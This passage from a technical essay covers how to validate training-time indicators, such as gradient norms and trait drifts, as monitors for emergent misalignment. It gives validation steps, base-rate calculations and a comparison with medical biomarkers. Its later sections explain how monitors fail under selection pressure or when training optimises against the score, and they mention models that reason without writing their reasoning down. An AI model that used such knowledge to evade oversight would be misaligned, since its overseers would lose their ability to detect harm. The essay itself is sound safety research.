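| Tail index of gradient noise (Şimşekli and colleagues) | Infinite variance | Similar values at many batch sizes | Independence of the pooled values; large batches, where the noise looked Gaussian |
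| Exponent of weight matrices (WeightWatcher) | Power law; model quality | Accuracy at unseen levels of label noise | Goodness of fit in most networks; varied hyperparameters; comparison with loss |
| Gradient-norm peak (Turner and colleagues) | Warning of emergent misalignment | Lead over behaviour in one run | Replication in a similar setup; matched benign runs; false-alarm rate |
| Lag-one autocorrelation | Warning of a sudden change | Simulated systems under slow outside pressure | Learning-rate cuts; labelled training runs |
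| Previous-token head (Howe) | Warning of a new capability | Runs that could not learn it; comparison with loss; lead time; a new learning rate | Harmful behaviour; capabilities whose components nobody knows |
| Seven trait drifts (Nghiem and colleagues) | Detection of emergent misalignment | Threshold from calibration data; new datasets; comparison with loss; matched benign runs | Gradient norm; advance warning; models misaligned from the start |

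Tan, Şimşekli, La Quang and their colleagues wanted to explain training, so they did not need to label runs by behaviour. Anyone who reuses their indicators as safety monitors needs those labels. The two indicators with the best evidence for prediction come with no claim about scaling, so no indicator in the table has passed the checks for both prediction and scaling.

### Steps for a scaling claim

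Scaling claims are cheaper to check because the tests need only the series itself. Each step below relies on the ones before it.

| Step | Test | What counts as failure | What failure rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the series | State the quantity, the order of its values and how often the program records it | Two analysts could build different series from the description, or the order is not time | Any statement about memory during training |
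| 2. Calibrate the estimator | Run it on at least 1,000 artificial series with known exponents, at the real length and with the real windows | The error is as large as the difference of interest, or changes with run length | Interpreting that difference, or comparing runs of different lengths |
| 3. Use short-memory surrogates | Simulate 199 series from a fitted short-memory model and compare their exponents with the real one | The real exponent is typical of the surrogates | Using this record as evidence of long-range dependence |
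| 4. Report the range and crossovers | Plot the slope at each window size against bands from simulated single-exponent series | The slope leaves the band | One exponent for the whole range |
| 5. Compare non-scaling alternatives | Fit a short-memory model to a series, or a lognormal to a distribution, and compare likelihoods | The alternative fits as well or better | The claim that the data establish a power law |

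The Hurst exponent of gradient noise fails step 1, even though the step sounds trivial. Wang and colleagues pass it in their study of how well recent weight movements predict later ones by defining one step of the time axis for each kind of training.

For a tail exponent, the surrogates in step 3 should be Gaussian values with the same correlations and unequal scales as the real data, because such values can appear to have infinite variance.

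The single weight from the quadratic model fails at step 3. A sum over many curvatures is harder to detect because it can pass steps 4 and 5 in a 10,000-step record even though its memory is short. Passing all five steps therefore supports a power law over the recorded range, but not at longer lags.

A developer who claims only that an indicator is predictive can skip steps 3 and 5 and the search for crossovers, because an indicator can sort runs correctly even if no power law exists. Step 1 still applies. Step 2 also applies to any fitted exponent, because a bias that changes with run length can cause the exponent to sort runs by length. The fitting range must also be the same for every run. The gradient norm involves no fit, so only step 1 applies to it.

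A developer who skips these steps can't describe the number as a measure of memory or heavy tails, and has no theory to predict when it will stop working. Only experiments with different training settings can show when it does.

### Steps for a prediction claim

The remaining steps need runs labelled by testing the model's behaviour.

| Step | Test | What counts as failure | What failure rules out |
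|---|---|---|---|
| 6. Fix the threshold | Choose the threshold, the behavioural questions and the definition of harm on calibration runs | Someone changes them after seeing the test results | Quoting the error rates from that test |
| 7. Test on unseen runs | Apply the unchanged monitor to new seeds and new datasets, and resample whole runs for the intervals | The upper end of an interval exceeds the error rate that the intended use allows | Use on data of that kind |
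| 8. Vary hyperparameters | Change the learning rate, batch size, schedule and run length one at a time | Error rates rise above the allowed limit at some settings | One threshold for all settings |
| 9. Beat loss and gradient norm | Calibrate all three on the same runs, at the same false-alarm rate | The new indicator misses as many harmful runs as the better of the other two | Any reason to prefer the new indicator |
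| 10. Use matched benign runs | Train on the same prompts with safe answers | Alarms are about as common as in the harmful runs | The claim that the indicator responds to harm rather than to learning |
| 11. Measure lead time | Count the steps from the alarm to the first dangerous checkpoint, using only data available at the time | The lead is shorter than the time needed to respond | Preventing the change, though the monitor may still detect it |
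| 12. Set conditions for recalibration | List the changes that void the calibration, and test the monitor after changes outside the list | Error rates rise after a change that the list omits | Relying on the old threshold after such a change |

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues chose theirs by cross-validation on calibration runs, using a score that gives precision (the share of alarms that are true) twice the weight of recall (the share of dangerous checkpoints caught). Thresholds of 5% and 6% scored almost the same (93.6% and 93.4%), and they chose 6% because it missed fewer dangerous checkpoints. A laboratory that uses alarms only to trigger more tests should give recall the greater weight, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary test, while a miss may let a harmful model through.

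The 6% threshold also determines which checkpoints are labeled dangerous, and these labels are noisy. With 72 answers per checkpoint, five misaligned answers are enough to cross the threshold. If all 72 are gradable and independent, a checkpoint with a true misalignment rate of 3% will be labeled dangerous about 6.5% of the time. With 400 independent answers, this would happen less than 0.1% of the time. A test set with few answers per checkpoint therefore can't be used to measure a very low false-alarm rate, because some of the monitor's apparent errors will be errors in the labels.

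The results of step 7 depend heavily on what is new about the unseen runs, and testing on new seeds shows little about how the monitor will do on new data. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed 8.4% of dangerous checkpoints when only the seed was new. When they held out the bad medical advice dataset instead, it missed 85% of that dataset's dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma.

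The learning rate was not varied as a test. The main runs all used a rate of 0.00004, except Llama's runs on insecure code, which used half that. The reported error rates are therefore little guide to those a laboratory would see when training at 0.0004.

In step 9, only the harmful runs that one indicator catches and the other misses help show which is better. If the indicators are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that catches such a run. The chance that the new indicator catches all of five independent runs of this kind is 1/32, or about 3%, so five is the smallest number that can show an advantage at the 5% level in a one-sided test.

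Step 10 can begin with as few as six runs, three harmful and three benign. There are 20 ways to choose which three score highest, so if the indicator is unrelated to harm, the probability that the three harmful runs all score above the benign ones is 1/20, which just reaches the 5% significance level.

The trait-drift monitor does poorly on step 11, with a median lead of zero and a longest lead of 20 steps. A laboratory that wants to stop a run before it becomes harmful also has to subtract the time it takes to confirm the alarm from the lead.

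Small changes can make recalibration necessary. Nghiem and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the 70 system prompts that define the trait directions. The monitor still ranked checkpoints almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.984 instead of 0.989, but at the same threshold it missed 8.8% of dangerous checkpoints instead of 1.8%. The list in step 12 should therefore include reworded prompts, a new model, a different way of updating the weights, longer runs and an already finetuned starting model.

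### Base rates and sample sizes

The share of alarms that are true depends on the base rate, the share of checkpoints in actual use that are dangerous. If b is the base rate, m the false negative rate and f the false positive rate, the share is

b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f]

The table shows the trait-drift monitor's rates, m = 1.8% and f = 2.0%, applied to 100,000 checkpoints. The base rate in the first row is from Nghiem and colleagues' test set.

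| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46% | 45,172 | 1,080 | 98% |
| 10% | 9,820 | 1,800 | 85% |
| 1% | 982 | 1,980 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |

At a base rate of 1%, about two alarms in three are false, even though the monitor performs as well as it did in the test. The 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so the share of true alarms at this base rate could be between 18% and 71%. At a base rate of 0.1%, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.1% for half of its alarms to be true.

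These rates are per checkpoint, but a laboratory usually makes decisions about whole runs. If false alarms were independent, a harmless run with 13 checkpoints would have a 23% chance of at least one. None of the 12 harmless runs in the test had a false alarm, but this is weak evidence because, even if those runs were independent, the true rate per run could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence.

When a monitor makes no errors in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is

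1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The trait-drift monitor raised an alarm at some point in all 24 dangerous runs, which cover eight combinations of model and dataset with three seeds each. If the runs were independent, the monitor's miss rate per run could still be as high as about 12%. If seeds of the same combination always gave the same result, there would be only eight independent cases, and the miss rate could be as high as 31%.

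Showing with 95% confidence that a monitor's miss rate is below 1% takes 299 harmful runs if it misses none, or 473 if it misses one. With 13 checkpoints per run and 72 prompts per checkpoint, 299 runs require about 280,000 graded answers. A laboratory can do this for short finetuning runs of small models, but not for its largest models. For a large model, it should report the upper bound on the miss rate that its runs support, which will usually be far above 1%.

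### What medicine requires of a biomarker

Medical researchers also use easily obtained measurements in place of the outcomes they care about, and US regulators have agreed on terms for judging them. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016) defines a biomarker as a measured characteristic that indicates a biological process or a response to treatment. The definition excludes measures of how a patient feels, functions or survives. Similarly, a gradient norm does not measure how a model behaves.

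The resource separates three questions about a test:

- Analytical validation asks whether it measures accurately and precisely under a fixed technical protocol.
- Clinical validation asks whether it acceptably identifies or predicts the condition of interest.
- Clinical utility asks whether using it improves health or provides useful information for treatment.

Steps 1 and 2 correspond roughly to analytical validation, and steps 6 to 11 to clinical validation. Steps 3 to 5 have no direct counterpart, since a blood test can be accurate and useful even if its values follow no particular law. None of the studies of training indicators examined clinical utility, which would require comparing the models a laboratory releases when it uses the monitor with those it releases when it doesn't.

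Medical validation also applies only to a stated context of use, which describes how and why people will use the tool. For the trait-drift monitor, this might be: "During adapter finetuning of Mistral 7B on 1,000 text examples, check the monitor every ten steps, and run the 72-prompt test after an alarm." A good validation result in this context would not justify using the monitor for full finetuning, or to stop a run without the test. The working group calls a biomarker fit for purpose when it has been validated enough for the proposed use, so a monitor that only triggers tests needs less evidence than one that replaces them.

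The strictest category is the validated surrogate endpoint, which can replace a direct measure of patient benefit in a drug trial. It requires both a clear mechanistic rationale and strong clinical evidence. No indicator in the first table has both a clear rationale and strong evidence linking it to harmful behaviour.

TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is the usual reference for reporting studies of clinical prediction models. It covers how the researchers defined the outcome, chose the sample size and measured performance, among other items. It sets no minimum performance, so a study can report every item and still describe a useless model. Applying it to training indicators would at least make it easy to see when a study leaves out something like the false-alarm rate.

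Validating a monitor is easier than validating a medical biomarker in one respect, because a laboratory can train the same model on reckless answers and on safe ones, whereas doctors can't give the same patient a disease and then start again without it. Most other differences from medicine make validation harder. A biomarker validated on thousands of patients can remain useful for decades because human biology changes slowly, but a laboratory may replace its model and training method within months. Survival is also a clearer outcome than misalignment, whose measured rate depends on the questions and the judge.

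In the United States, medicine also has a formal regulatory process for qualifying a biomarker for a stated use, and training monitors have no equivalent. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitors for internally used AI agents, such as the claim that they would detect an agent operating without authorization. This would fill part of the gap for agent monitors. The same arrangement could suit training monitors, because outsiders rarely have access to the checkpoints.

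### When the number influences training

Error rates measured on ordinary runs stop applying once a laboratory uses the monitor to choose among runs. If the laboratory discards every run that triggers an alarm, any harmful runs that remain are ones the monitor missed, so checking the remaining runs with the same monitor would not detect them.

Retrying has a similar effect. Suppose each training run on some harmful dataset has a 1.8% chance of not triggering the alarm, independently of the others. A laboratory that keeps changing the seed until no alarm sounds has a 30% chance of accepting a harmful model within 20 attempts. This can happen unintentionally, when an engineer assumes that an alarm is false and restarts the run.

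Choosing the model with the best reading also exaggerates the improvement. Suppose an indicator equals the true harm plus an independent error with the same distribution as the harm. If a laboratory trains 100 models and keeps the one with the lowest reading, on average half of that model's apparent advantage over the others is error.

A choice of indicator that looks good on calibration data can also fail on new runs. Nghiem and colleagues looked for three traits that could replace all seven. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness had the best worst-case AUROC on the calibration data, but on the test data this set missed 63 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, including every one from Llama. They chose another set, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, by removing one trait at a time, and it made the same number of errors as the full set. Both choices used only calibration data, so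 the difference appeared only on new runs.

Training a model directly to lower the score puts more pressure on the score than selection does. Gradient descent changes whatever lowers the score most easily, which may be the harmful behaviour or only how that behaviour appears in the score. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) similarly warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the opportunity to detect bad intent by reading a model's written reasoning may be fragile, and they recommend that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

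Fresh validation means new harmful runs made with the changed training procedure, and labels from behavioural questions that were not used in the selection. If the procedure rarely produces harmful models, the laboratory has to add harmful data to produce them. It can also keep a second indicator out of all training decisions to shield it from this pressure. That protection is only partial, because pressure on the first indicator also affects the second if the two are correlated.

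### A weak monitor as a trigger for further tests

A monitor that makes too many errors to base decisions on can still help a laboratory choose which checkpoints to test. If 1% of 10,000 checkpoints are dangerous, the trait-drift monitor would flag about 296, including 98 of the 100 dangerous ones. Testing only those 296 would take about 3% of the work of testing everything. Training loss, with its 47.0% miss rate, would flag about 1,627 and catch 53 dangerous ones, more than three times as many as the same number of random tests would find.

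Developers already use detectors that take little compute in this way for other purposes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for its internal traffic that starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Later layers include a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a human response. OpenAI evaluates the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and through audits and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. The January 2026 highlights in the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* report that combining probes with a stronger classifier to catch misuse can reduce both costs and errors.

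Developers and public bodies were cautious about safety monitors in late 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026) explains that Anthropic worries about losing the ability to catch problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. Its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes monitors that read internal activity more urgent. Anthropic already runs some of these monitors in production, using tools that translate the activity into text, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Technical primer* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, likewise says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

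These statements concern monitors that look for misbehaviour in a model's activity. Most such monitors are more directly connected to misbehaviour than a gradient norm or a memory exponent is, so it would be odd to require less evidence for these scalars.

The main objection to a weak trigger is that people may treat the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind makes a similar point about interpretability. He expects it to be useful for demonstrating misalignment, but adds that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

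A scalar monitor's miss rate determines how much the absence of an alarm lowers the probability of danger, but a quiet dashboard looks the same whether that rate is high or low. At a base rate of 1%, a checkpoint that the trait-drift monitor doesn't flag has about a 0.02% chance of being dangerous. If the monitor is training loss, the chance is still 0.56%, so the absence of an alarm removes less than half of the risk. The original trait-drift monitor never raised an alarm for the model that was misaligned before finetuning began, so its silence was no evidence that the model was safe.

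The objection is strongest where the monitor replaces tests the laboratory would otherwise have run. A laboratory can avoid much of the danger by giving the final checkpoint a full behavioural test whatever the monitor shows, and using alarms only to add tests earlier in the run. This saves less testing, but final checkpoints are a small share of the total.

The laboratory also needs a way to notice that the monitor has stopped working. Testing random unflagged checkpoints is slow. If the miss rate rose to 20% at a base rate of 1%, only about 0.2% of unflagged checkpoints would be dangerous, and the laboratory would need roughly 1,500 tests for a 95% chance of finding one. Occasionally training on known harmful data is much faster, because at the same miss rate, 14 such runs would give the same chance of finding a miss. However, these runs cover only the kinds of harm the laboratory has already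 thought of, so it still needs some random tests to look for others.
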